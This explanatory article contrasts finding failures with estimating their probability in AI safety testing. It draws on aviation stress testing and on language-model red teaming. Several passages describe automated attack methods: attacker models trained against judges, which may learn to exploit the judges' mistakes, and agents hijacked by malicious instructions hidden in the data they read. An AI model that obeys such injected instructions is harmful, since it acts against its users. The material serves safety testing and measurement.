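# Finding failures versus estimating their probability in AI safety testing

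## What a safety test needs: an event, a detector and a distribution

AI safety testers try to learn whether a system behaves dangerously, usually before its developer releases it. An engineer can sometimes prove that no input to a small program leads to a forbidden result, but such proofs do not scale to the large neural networks in practical use, as a post by the Stanford AI Lab explains. Testers therefore run the system on many cases and look at what happens. If they want to know whether the system can fail in a given way at all, they search for a case in which it does. This search is called falsification, adversarial search or, for language models, red teaming. Testers may instead want to know how often the system will fail in use, which requires estimating a probability.

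Suppose an assistant, a language model behind a chat window, answers a billion requests a day. The figure is realistic, since United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts ChatGPT's traffic at about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025. The developer fears that the assistant will tell an adult to take more than the usual maximum of 4 grams of paracetamol in a day. A tester who obtains one such answer has shown that the assistant can fail this way, but has learned almost nothing about how often it will. The rate could be one in a thousand requests, which means a million bad answers a day, or one in a hundred billion, which means one bad answer about every hundred days.

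Both questions matter in practice. A user who finds a wording that reliably produces the bad answer can publish it, and then it matters little how rare the wording used to be. For failures that arise by chance in ordinary operation, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) say in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that safe deployment depends on how often a catastrophic event might occur, not on whether it can.

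### The failure event and the detector

The system under test includes everything that shapes the response: the model, its text-generation settings, the developer's instructions that precede the user's message, the tools it can call and any filter on its output. Changing any of these can change the failure rate.

The failure event E is the set of outcomes that count as failures, which the tester fixes before the test. In the example, E contains every response that tells an adult to take more than 4 grams of paracetamol in a day, whatever its wording. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives a standard example from aviation, in which two aircraft have a near mid-air collision when they are simultaneously less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically.

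Such an event violates what computer scientists call a safety property, a claim that a certain bad thing will not happen. One recorded flight in which the aircraft come too close refutes the claim. No finite recording can refute a liveness property, a claim that a good thing will eventually happen, because the good thing might still happen later. Corso and colleagues consider only safety properties because a concrete counterexample can show the violation.

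An outcome can extend beyond a single sentence or instant. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent (a language model that acts through software tools) whose tool calls together delete important data. Each call may look harmless, and only the whole run belongs to the failure event.

The detector is the procedure that decides whether E has occurred in each outcome. It can be a rule, a trained classifier, a language model acting as judge, or a person. For the two aircraft, it compares two distances with two thresholds. The check is just as exact in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), where the event is that the model's next token (a word or piece of a word) is one particular token chosen beforehand. Medical advice is harder to check exactly. A rule that looks for a number of grams above four will miss a response that recommends nine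 500-milligram tablets, although that comes to 4.5 grams and belongs to E. The test counts what the detector flags, so any mismatch between the detector and what the tester means by failure affects the result.

### The failure probability

How often a system fails depends on which inputs it receives and how often it receives each one. The deployment distribution p gives every possible input x a probability p(x), the chance that a case drawn at random from real use is exactly x, and these probabilities add up to one. For a chat assistant, x is the user's message together with the conversation so far and any attached documents. For an agent, x is the wider situation in which the agent starts work.

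The other ingredient is the per-query probability, P(E | x), which is the long-run share of responses that fall in E when the system responds repeatedly to the same input x. It can lie anywhere between zero and one because a language model normally draws each token at random, using probabilities it computes from the text so far. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call it the elicitation probability of a query in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, and Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) call it query-risk in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*.

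The failure probability combines the two:

$$P(E) = \sum_x p(x)\,P(E \mid x)$$

The overall probability of failure is the chance that each input arrives times the chance that it then produces a failure, added up over all inputs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which deals with language models whose errors have become rare, uses the same product.

Invented numbers for the paracetamol case make the formula concrete. Each row groups inputs that share the same per-query probability.

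| Kind of request | Share of all requests | Per-query probability | Product | Failures per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question about the dose | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0000001 | 100 |
| Long request that mixes several medicines and units | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 | 0.000000005 | 5 |
| Everything else | the rest | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The failure probability is 0.000000105, or about one in 9.5 million, so if the developer receives a billion requests a day, it should expect 105 of them to fail. The long request accounts for only five of those failures, even though it fails half the time. The other hundred come from the plain question, which nearly always gets a sound answer but is 100,000 times as common.

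Nobody can carry out this sum for a real language model. GPT-2 Small chooses each token from a vocabulary of 50,257, which Yang and colleagues calculate allows about 10<sup>47</sup> different ten-token sequences. Testers therefore can't compute even a single input's per-query probability by enumerating every possible output, and have to estimate it from samples.

A failure probability also has to be read together with the number of requests, because the expected number of failures in n requests is n times P(E). Angell and colleagues calculate that a model with a failure probability of one in a million, given a million queries a day, would produce one harmful output a day on average. That average is correct, but some days would have no failures and others two or more. If the requests are independent, the chance of at least one failure on a given day is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)<sup>1,000,000</sup>,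 or about 63 percent. A footnote in their paper treats the average and this chance as roughly equal, which holds only when both are small. Jones and colleagues call the chance of at least one failure aggregate risk, the probability that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour when the model answers each of them once.

### Two sources of chance

In the formula, both the input and the system's sampled response to it are random. Most everyday testing accounts only for the randomness in the input.

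The assistant gives a dangerous answer to the table's plain question about the dose about once in 10,000 times. If 10,000 testers each ask it once, about 9,999 of them will see a correct answer and may well record the question as safe. A tester who asks it 10,000 times should expect one failure on average, and has about a 63 percent chance of seeing at least one. A million users ask it every day, and about a hundred of them receive dangerous advice. Only the number of draws differs between these cases, since the question and the system are the same.

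Angell and colleagues looked for this effect in five fairly small open models that had undergone safety training. They used 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, without jailbreaks (wording designed to get around safety training). Their detector was a language model that the benchmark's makers had trained as a judge. It scores each response from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted 0.75 or more as harmful. They first took one response per request by greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token and so gives the same response every time. Then they sampled 10,000 responses per request at random. The share of requests with at least one harmful response rose from 1.6 to 74.0 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, from 1.6 to 63.9 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 0.3 to 17.9 percent for Olmo-3-7B.

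Some of that rise may come from judge errors, since each of the 10,000 responses is a chance for a false alarm. But only a lot of error could account for increases this large across all five models, and the formula predicts a rise for any input whose per-query probability is small but not zero.

The input matters just as much, and x must mean its exact wording. When Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase the requests without adversarial intent, the estimated per-query probabilities often changed by several orders of magnitude. Phi-4's estimated probability of producing harmful output was about one in a million for a question about how best to spread xenophobic attitudes, but 0.19 for the most harmful of the question's 25 paraphrases.

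Researchers often fix one source of chance to study the other. Wu and Hilton run their models deterministically, so the per-query probability of producing the target token is either one or zero. The failure probability is then the total probability of the inputs that produce it. Their inputs are random strings of specified kinds, such as hexadecimal characters or fragments of Python code, and the events they study have probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Yang and colleagues instead fix the input and let only the response vary, so the distribution p puts all its weight on one x. They acknowledge that the risk in deployment may be an average over many inputs.

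A failure probability of one in a million means different things in the two set-ups. With a deterministic system, one input in a million (weighted by p) fails, and it fails every time someone repeats it. With a fixed input and random outputs, that input fails once in a million tries on average, so a user who repeats it will almost certainly get a harmless response. A reported failure probability is hard to interpret without knowing whether it averages over inputs or over the system's random outputs.

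### Finding a failure, the likeliest failure, or the failure probability

Corso and colleagues divide safety validation into three tasks. They consider a system, such as an aircraft collision avoidance program, operating in a simulated environment. The tester perturbs the environment with disturbances, such as sensor noise, weather or the behaviour of other vehicles, and an input x is a whole sequence of them. The same sequence always produces the same course of events in the simulation, so x is the only source of randomness.

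Falsification is the search for any failure. The tester supplies the system, the failure event with its detector, and the range of disturbances the search may use. The search returns either a counterexample, which is one sequence x that leads to a failure, or nothing. The definition doesn't depend on the deployment distribution, so a one-in-a-trillion sequence is as good a counterexample as a common one.

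In most-likely failure analysis, the tester also supplies p and looks for the failing sequence with the highest p(x). The output is still a single concrete case. The tester needs only relative likelihoods to compare sequences, not their absolute probabilities. *Adaptive Stress Testing*, by Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, explains why this is a separate task. Engineers cannot eliminate failures completely in applications such as autonomous driving, so they want to know which failures are most likely.

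Failure probability estimation also needs p, specifically its absolute probabilities or at least the ability to draw cases from it. It returns an estimate of P(E) and doesn't have to include an example of a failure.

Suppose exactly five disturbance sequences end in a near mid-air collision, with probabilities of 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 in a million. Falsification may return any of the five. Most-likely failure analysis, if it succeeds, returns the one with probability 4 in a million. The failure probability is the sum of all five, 10 in a million. In a realistic simulation, an enormous number of sequences can end in failure, and even the most likely one may account for only a tiny part of the failure probability.

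The same division applies to a language model if we treat the random choice of response as part of the disturbance. An input x and sampled response y then have probability p(x) times P(y | x) as a pair. We can look for any pair in E, look for the most probable pair in E, or estimate the total probability of all pairs in E, which is again P(E). The Stanford AI Lab describes a similar approach in a test of an aircraft collision avoidance system, where the searchers could influence the simulation only through the seed of its random number generator.

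This vocabulary comes from the engineering of systems such as cars, aircraft, robots and planetary rovers, which the survey by Corso and colleagues covers. *Algorithms for Validation*, a later textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues from the same circle of researchers, still presents falsification and failure probability estimation as separate techniques. In 2024, Wu and Hilton studied in language models a problem that earlier work had posed for computer vision. By October 2026, Liu, Didier and colleagues, in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, were applying the terms of rare-event estimation to safety-related tasks on small and modern large language models.

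## Searching for a failure

A tester could look for a counterexample by running the system with random disturbances until a run ends in failure. Corso and colleagues call this approach naive, because it can take an impractical number of runs when failures are rare. Most practical methods therefore use the results of earlier runs to choose later ones. The searcher, usually a program, proposes a case, and the tester runs the system on it. A scoring rule converts the recorded outcome into a number for how close the run came to failure. The searcher uses that number to propose the next case, and this repeats until the detector reports a failure or the budget runs out.

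Methods differ mainly in how they pick the next case. Genetic algorithms recombine and alter the cases that have scored best so far. Other methods build a sequence of disturbances piece by piece and steer the simulation towards situations it has not yet visited. According to the Stanford AI Lab, researchers used a method of the second kind on an adaptive cruise control system and found failures involving complicated movements of the car in front, which ordinary sampling would rarely produce.

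### How near a run came to failing

For physical systems, the usual score is the margin by which the safety property holds, which engineers call its robustness. In the aircraft example, two aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. If d<sub>h</sub>(t) and d<sub>v</sub>(t) are the horizontal and vertical distances at time t, the margin at that time is

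$$m(t) = \max\big(d_h(t) - 500,\; d_v(t) - 100\big)$$

The formula takes the larger of the two numbers because the aircraft are safe if they are far enough apart in either direction. The margin of the whole flight is the smallest value of m(t) during it. A large positive margin means the aircraft never came close to violating the property, and a small positive one means they did come close. A negative margin means they violated it, and its size shows by how much.

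A simple example shows how the loop works. Two aircraft start 600 feet apart vertically and pass each other 36 seconds later, 300 feet apart horizontally. The searcher controls one disturbance, the higher aircraft's constant vertical speed. The avoidance system under test issues no alerts. To keep the arithmetic simple, the score is the margin at the moment of passing.

| Run | Vertical speed (feet per minute) | Vertical distance at passing (feet) | Margin (feet) | Next move |
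|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 600 | 500 | try a climb |
| 2 | +300 | 780 | 680 | worse, so try a descent |
| 3 | −300 | 420 | 320 | better, so descend faster |
| 4 | −600 | 240 | 140 | better, so descend faster |
| 5 | −900 | 60 | −40 | counterexample, stop |

In the fifth run the horizontal term is 300 − 500 = −200 and the vertical term is 60 − 100 = −40. The larger is −40, so the aircraft have had a near mid-air collision. The searcher needed only the score after each run and didn't have to know how the system works.

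A score can also be misleading. Corso and colleagues warn that the variable with the largest numbers may dominate the margin, for example when horizontal distances are in the thousands of feet and vertical ones in the hundreds. Rescaling the variables helps, but the tester must know their ranges in advance. For simple properties such as avoiding a collision, many testers instead use the miss distance, the straight-line distance at the closest point. If one aircraft passes 150 feet directly above another, their miss distance is 150 feet, but this is not a near mid-air collision. Two aircraft 450 feet apart horizontally and 90 feet vertically do have a near mid-air collision, even though their miss distance is larger, at about 459 feet. The score can therefore only guide the search, and the tester must rely on the detector to determine when to stop.

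### When there is only pass or fail

If the only feedback had been pass or fail, the first four runs in the table would all have had the same result, with no sign that descending was better than climbing.

Guessing would still work in this encounter. Any vertical speed between about −1,167 and −833 feet per minute produces a failure, so a searcher that picks speeds uniformly between −3,000 and +3,000 hits that band about once in 18 tries. But if a failure required five independent settings, each within a band that narrow, a random pick would succeed about once in 1.9 million tries (18<sup>5</sup>). A graded score that responds to each setting separately would let the searcher correct them one at a time.

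*Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) studies this problem with a simulated car that approaches a crosswalk at 25 miles an hour while a pedestrian crosses. At each step the searcher sets six numbers, which control the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity. In the easy version, the penalty for a run without a collision grows with the final distance between the car and the pedestrian. The medium and hard versions omit that distance term, and in both a collision requires unlikely disturbances. The hard version also divides the same five seconds into 100 steps instead of 50.

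The searcher still received a reward for choosing probable disturbances. Koren and Kochenderfer note that this reward can lead the search away from failure, because a mature system fails only after a series of improbable disturbances. Go-Explore, an algorithm others had developed for video games in which the player rarely scores, avoids this problem by exploring systematically. It stores points reached in earlier runs, replays a run up to one of them and continues at random from there. It is more likely to choose points that it has seldom tried or that have led to good rewards. With this method, Koren and Kochenderfer found collisions in scenarios where two of their earlier searchers had found none. A graded score therefore helps greatly but is not strictly necessary, at least in a simulation this small.

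### Adaptive stress testing

A searcher that cares only about the margin will accept any failure, including one that requires a pilot to fly absurdly. Lee and colleagues developed adaptive stress testing to find the most likely failure instead. They give the search to a reinforcement learner, a program that tries actions, receives numerical rewards and shifts towards the actions that earn more. Here the actions are disturbances, and the reward is

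$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without failure} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step } t \end{cases}$$

R<sub>E</sub> is a fixed bonus, d is the miss distance, and p(x<sub>t</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>) is the likelihood of the disturbance x<sub>t</sub> in the current situation s<sub>t</sub>. A path's likelihood is the product of its steps' likelihoods, but the learner adds up its rewards, so the reward uses the logarithm of each likelihood. Adding these logarithms ranks paths in the same order as multiplying the likelihoods.

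Suppose two paths of three steps both end in a collision. The first path's steps have probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which multiply to 0.001, and their natural logarithms add up to about −6.9. The second path's steps have probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0.001, which multiply to 0.00025, and their logarithms add up to about −8.3. The learner gets a higher reward for the first path, although most of the second consists of ordinary events. The bonus must be large enough, compared with the miss penalty and the logarithms, that any failure gets a higher total reward than any safe run. Once the learner has found a failure, it uses the rest of the search to look for a more probable one.

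When no measure of distance exists, Lee and colleagues use a large constant penalty instead of the miss distance. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes an aircraft set-up that uses such a penalty, with no heuristic to guide the learner.

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to replace TCAS. Both systems track the surrounding traffic and tell pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. The researchers had ACAS X only as a compiled program and could not read its internal state, so their learner chose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. Replaying the same seeds recreated any earlier situation exactly.

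The learner was a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of the choices tried so far. When it returns to a situation s, it either tries a new seed or picks the known seed x with the highest value of

$$Q(s,x) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s,x)}}$$

Q(s,x) is the average total reward that has followed choosing seed x in situation s, N(s) counts the visits to s, N(s,x) counts how often the learner chose x there, and c is a constant. The second term is large for seeds the learner has rarely tried, which keeps it from settling too early on the first promising one. Beyond the edge of the tree, the learner chooses seeds at random until the run ends, and then updates the averages along the path.

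In their main test, Lee and colleagues drew 100 starting positions for two aircraft from a statistical model based on US radar data, sampling so that conflicts were likely. The sensors had no noise. Pilots obeyed a first instruction after five seconds and later ones after three. When no instruction was active, the learner controlled how they flew. The learner found a near mid-air collision in 18 of the 100 encounters, using up to 2,000 simulated flights for each. In a separate test with three aircraft, it found near mid-air collisions in 25 of 100 encounters.

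In several of the two-aircraft failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded. In one, this meant that a pilot told to climb began the climb from below the other aircraft. In others, a pilot first manoeuvred against the instruction. The three-aircraft search exposed a weakness in the system's logic, which coordinates aircraft in pairs. All three aircraft could receive conflicting messages and then be told to climb at the same rate, so they closed in on one another without gaining vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew of the problem and were working on it.

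The researchers also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side with the same seeds and rewarded the learner for collisions that occurred with one system but not the other. They kept the ten best paths from each of 2,700 starting positions. Of these 27,000 paths, 28 ended in a collision only when the aircraft used ACAS X. When they reversed the roles, 39 ended in a collision only when the aircraft used TCAS. This agrees with large random simulations, in which ACAS X was also safer. The size of the gap is less meaningful, because the ten paths from one starting position are often variants of each other. The 28 collisions came from only 10 starting positions and the 39 from 22.

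### Why the likeliest failure is not the failure probability

Adaptive stress testing returns a single failing path, not an estimate of risk, even though it uses the disturbance probabilities. Suppose system A has exactly one failing path, with a probability of one in a million, while system B has 100,000 failing paths, each with a probability of one in a billion. A's failing path is a thousand times as likely as any one of B's, but B is a hundred times as likely to fail overall, with a total probability of one in 10,000.

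Realistic simulations tend to resemble system B, because a pilot who begins a turn a fraction of a second later, or banks a degree more steeply, takes a different path to much the same collision.

When disturbances such as turn rates are continuous, any exact path has probability zero, so Lee and colleagues report probability densities instead, which they call an unnormalised measure of likelihood. One of their two-aircraft collisions has a density of 5.3 × 10<sup>−18</sup>, but that number depends on the units. If the simulator measured turn rates per minute instead of per second, the density would shrink by a factor of 60 at every step, although the flight would be the same. Researchers can use densities to rank paths within one simulation, but can't read them as frequencies.

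The same article quotes failure probabilities that other researchers estimated by simulating very large numbers of encounters. In one set of almost six million encounters, the probability of a near mid-air collision was about 1.7 in 10,000 with a later ACAS X prototype and 2.2 in 10,000 with TCAS. Neither probability can be calculated from the collision's density.

A path search also relies on the disturbance model to determine which paths are likely. In some of the collisions, a pilot suddenly climbed or dived towards another aircraft just before passing it. Lee and colleagues judge that these collisions are even rarer than their model implied, because real pilots receive earlier traffic alerts, which the simulator did not include.

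### Automated red teaming of language models

When the system being tested is a language model, the searcher is often another language model. *AdversaBench* (2026) credits Perez and colleagues with showing in 2022 that one model can generate test inputs for another at scale. According to *TriPlay-RL* (2026), the early methods needed many queries and produced test cases with little variety, and some later researchers treated red teaming explicitly as a search problem. In the basic set-up, an attacker model proposes inputs, the target (the system under test) responds, and a judge assesses the response.

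The search can run without changing the attacker's parameters. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026) uses such a search to attack an agent. The tester runs the current proposal from a fresh starting state, and a judge decides whether the attack succeeded. If it did, the search returns that input and stops. Otherwise, the target's own session produces a written diagnosis of why the attempt failed, and a separate attacker model uses the diagnosis and the history of attempts to write the next proposal. The search ends after a fixed number of rounds if no attack succeeds. Because the judge returns only yes or no, the written diagnosis guides the search in place of a graded score.

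Other systems use numerical scores. In *CART* (2026), the judge rates the quality of the target's answer from 0 to 100 and the next round uses that rating, so a low rating serves the same purpose as a small miss distance. Several recent projects train the attacker by reinforcement learning. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), the judge follows a written rubric for each goal, and the attacker receives one of three reward values.

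*Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a loop in which the attacker makes several attempts at each goal. The training step compares attempts at the same goal and makes the better ones more likely. This method depends heavily on a graded score. Suppose an untrained attacker succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and makes eight attempts per goal. If the score is pass or fail, all eight attempts will score zero for more than 99 percent of goals, and the attacker will learn nothing from them. With graded scores, the attacker can still learn from the failed attempts that scored highest.

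The judge's grade is a weaker guide than a distance in feet. Two aircraft 200 feet apart are always closer than two 400 feet apart, but an answer graded 40 may not be closer to a dangerous one than an answer graded 60. An attacker that trains against a judge may also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Some designers add checks for these reasons. *AdversaBench* counts a failure immediately only if all the judges agree, and another model decides the split cases. The general-purpose attacker trained with smaller judges, in some runs the target model itself, but a much larger judge graded part of the final evaluation.

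*ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies adaptive stress testing to language models. It rewards an attacker both for unsafe continuations, which a safety classifier grades from 0 to 1, and for using text to which the target model assigns high probability. When rewarded for unsafety alone, the attacker drifted towards improbable text. With both rewards, it found text that was more probable and produced unsafe output more often than text from the comparison methods. This probability is the chance that the target model would write the text itself. It is weak evidence of how often a user would send that text, so even the most likely failure by this measure may be rare in real use.

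### What a counterexample establishes

A counterexample proves that the failure is possible, provided that the detector has judged it correctly. Engineers can also study it. Lee and colleagues, for example, could replay each collision from its seeds, follow every instruction the system gave and sort the cases by cause. For a language model that samples its responses, the tester must record the model settings and the failing response as well as the input, because the same input may produce a harmless answer next time.

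Developers can also train against the failures they find. *TriPlay-RL* combines an attacker, a defender and an evaluator in one training loop, so that the defender meets new attacks as the attacker improves. In aviation, developers change the system's logic and run the search again. These changes can have drawbacks, however. ACAS X could issue instructions earlier to guard against sudden manoeuvres, but Lee and colleagues note that pilots would then receive more alerts, and the designer has to weigh those alerts against the risk of a very rare collision.

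A counterexample does not always reveal a defect. Lee and colleagues observe that in many settings a sufficiently hostile environment can almost always force a failure, for example when an oncoming car swerves into the lane at the last moment. They doubt that any system could have resolved one of their three-aircraft encounters, in which the middle aircraft had traffic closing in from above and below. In another collision, it was unclear how the two aircraft could have reached their starting positions.

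The counterexample also does not show how common the failure is or how many other failures remain. Fixing that failure may remove a whole family of failures or only that exact case, and the developer has to search again to find out which.

### When the search finds nothing

In 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters, the search returned a path without a collision. Lee and colleagues say this result is ambiguous because there may have been no reachable collision from that starting position, or the learner may have missed one. They also compared their learner with random simulation on the same kinds of encounter, giving both the same computing time. The learner found more collisions as the time increased, while random simulation found none at any of the computing times tried.

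The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, draws the same conclusion for red teaming. It says that failing to identify risks does not imply that those risks are low, because bugs frequently escape detection, especially when the red team has limited access or resources. It adds that the team's composition, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools can significantly influence the outcome. It also cites research that questions whether red teaming can produce reliable and reproducible results.

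The number of attempts alone can determine whether a team finds a failure, as with the question about the paracetamol dose. If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of success, a team has about a 10 percent chance of finding the failure in 10 attempts and more than a 99 percent chance in 500.

A team's instructions and skills determine which failures it looks for. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) criticizes the field for lacking an agreed scope, structure or criteria for assessment. Citing earlier studies, it reports that most testing takes place in English and that many company red teamers know little about linguistics, law or other fields outside their technical training. The judge in *CART* has instructions to record a failure when a model applies materially weaker safeguards in one language than in another. A team that works only in English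 could miss this failure no matter how many rounds it runs.

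## Why found failures do not give a failure rate

Finding hundreds of failures does not show how often a system fails in use. Suppose an assistant that answers a billion requests a day fails on two kinds of input. Region A contains odd inputs, such as a question about medicine followed by a long string of meaningless characters. The chance that a request in deployment falls in this region is one in a billion, and the assistant fails on every such request. Region B contains ordinary-looking requests. The chance that a request falls there is one in 10,000, and the assistant fails on these one time in ten. A red team uses an automated search to find 500 failures, all in region A.

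| Region | Share of all requests | Per-query probability | Failures per day | Failures the search found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: odd inputs | 1 in a billion | 1 | 1 | 500 |
| B: ordinary-looking requests | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 10,000 | 0 |

The failure probability is 0.000000001 + 0.00001, or about one in 100,000, so the developer should expect about 10,001 failures a day. A second assistant that also fails in region A but handles every request in region B correctly would fail only about once a day. The search returns the same 500 failures from region A for both assistants, although the first fails about 10,000 times as often as the second.

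This can happen without any fault in the search. A searcher that learns from its successes tends to stay in a region like A, because every variation it tries there works. In region B only one attempt in ten works, so even if the searcher tried a few requests there, its low scores would lead it back to A.

### The search draws from its own distribution

In each round, a search proposes each possible input with some probability. These probabilities start from what the attacker tends to produce and change as the attacker learns. In plain falsification, the deployment distribution does not affect them. The number of failures found therefore depends heavily on the search and its budget. If the red team had run the search twice as long, it might have collected 1,000 failures from the same assistant.

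A tester could in principle correct for this with importance sampling, which weights each case by its probability in deployment divided by its probability in the search. But the tester usually doesn't know the probability in the search. If an attacker model rewrites its proposals after reading about earlier attempts, and a person discards some of them, nobody can calculate how likely the whole process was to produce a given input. The probability in deployment can be just as hard to obtain. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) points out that importance sampling needs the exact probability of each input under the original distribution.

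Weights can correct for how often the search visited a region, but this search never drew a failure from region B, so even perfect weights would leave any failures there out of the estimate.

Found failures give a lower bound on the overall failure probability if the tester knows how common each one is in deployment. The tester multiplies each distinct input's deployment probability by its per-query failure probability and adds up the products. For the 500 inputs from region A, the sum can't exceed one in a billion. The true failure probability is about 10,000 times that.

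### Repairing the failures that the search found

If the developer repairs region A completely, the search finds no failures, but the number of failures per day falls only from 10,001 to 10,000. If the developer repairs region B instead, the number falls to one per day, but the search still returns 500 hits.

The second repair keeps the failure rate low only as long as people rarely send the odd inputs. If someone publishes one of those inputs and 1,000 people each send it ten times a day, the deployment distribution changes and the assistant is back to 10,000 failures a day, even though the system is the same.

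Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, make this dependence explicit. Their method estimates the probability of a jailbreak for a population in which a chosen fraction η (eta) of users is adversarial. If attackers send a fraction η of all requests, the failure probability is

$$P(E) = (1-\eta)\,P_{\text{ordinary}} + \eta\,P_{\text{attack}}$$

Here P<sub>ordinary</sub> is the probability that an ordinary request causes a failure, and P<sub>attack</sub> is the probability that an attacker's request does. With region B repaired, P<sub>ordinary</sub> is one in a billion. An attacker with a working input from region A succeeds every time, so P<sub>attack</sub> is 1. If attackers send one request in 100,000, they cause nearly all the failures. A developer who worries about attackers therefore has good reason to repair region A, even though the repair barely changes today's rate.

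### What an attack success rate measures

Testers often summarise a search by its attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce a failure. If the red team needed 2,000 attempts to find its 500 failures, the rate is 25 percent for both assistants, even though one has a failure probability of one in 100,000 and the other one in a billion. The rate depends on the attacker, the judge, the number of attempts and the set of prompts, as well as on the assistant.

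How often an agent fails can depend heavily on who attacks it. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), staff at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They hid malicious instructions in the data the agent read and checked whether it carried them out. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time. The staff then worked with red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute to build attacks for this model, and the best one succeeded 81 percent of the time. They developed the new attacks on one set of user tasks and measured them on another, so the increase doesn't come from tuning the attacks to the test tasks.

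More attempts also raise the measured success rate. CAISI tested attacks on five malicious tasks, where the average success rate was 57 percent, and trying each attack 25 times raised the average to 80 percent. If every attack had a 57 percent chance of success on each independent attempt, almost all would have succeeded at least once in 25 attempts. Because the average reached only 80 percent, some attacks must have had a chance close to zero, which a single average can't show.

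The failure rate also depends on what is counted. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports two counts from the same runs, in which an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Against the model with extended thinking and no additional safeguards, 0.56 percent of the attempts succeeded, or about 45 out of 8,000. But at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios, or 32.5 percent. The two counts can also move in opposite directions. When Anthropic added a safeguard to another model, Claude Mythos 5, the share of successful attempts fell from 0.45 to 0.41 percent, while the number of scenarios with a success rose from 8 to 11. Such small differences may be due to chance, but a reader's impression would still depend on which count they saw.

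The choice of evaluator can change the measured failure rate even when the model's responses stay the same. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, applied eight automated evaluators to the same 1,040 responses, which came from one attack on two open models, Llama-2 and Llama-3. The attack success rate ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 percent, depending on the evaluator and the model. Llama-3 looked safer than Llama-2 under HarmBench, a safety classifier (1.9 versus 4.4 percent), but more dangerous under OpenAI's moderation classifier (7.7 versus 3.5 percent). A human annotator's labels gave similar rates for the two models, 5.0 percent for Llama-3 and 4.2 percent for Llama-2.

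Much of this disagreement comes from how two evaluators labeled refusals and misinformation. The moderation classifier flagged 34 Llama-3 responses that the annotator did not count as successes, and 32 of them appear to be refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. HarmBench missed 16 of the 26 Llama-3 successes that the annotator counted, and 14 of those were responses to requests for misinformation. Wan and colleagues treat this one person's labels as a reference point, not as the truth. The HarmBench gap was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Six of the eight evaluators put the two models within one percentage point of each other, but a tester who used only one of the other two could have published either conclusion, depending on which one they chose.

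### When two attack success rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates do not support the conclusions that researchers draw from them. They treat a reported rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as the survival rate in a clinical trial is an estimate for a wider population of patients. Three things define that probability: what counts as success, which harmful goals the attacker might have and how common each is, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's resources and knowledge. A comparison of two rates is meaningful if it meets two conditions:

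- The underlying probabilities must themselves be worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence. A doctor would not compare two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another, however many patients were in the trial.
- Each reported rate must be a valid measurement of its underlying probability. The prompts have to represent the goals in question, and the judge has to apply the intended definition of success accurately enough.

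Their main example of a failure of coherence compares two attacks on Llama 2 13B-chat. Generation exploitation, which varies the model's text-generation settings, had a reported success rate of 0.89. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which adds an optimised string of characters to the prompt, had a rate of 0.31. The researchers who published these figures concluded that generation exploitation was more effective. But that attack used 392 responses to each prompt, 8 under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge, whereas for GCG the judge saw the only response sampled.

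A prompt that succeeds only 1 percent of the time has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent responses. We therefore can't tell from the gap between 0.89 and 0.31 which attack is better, because the extra responses alone could have produced it. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison that would also give GCG 392 chances, by using the strings from earlier steps of its optimisation.

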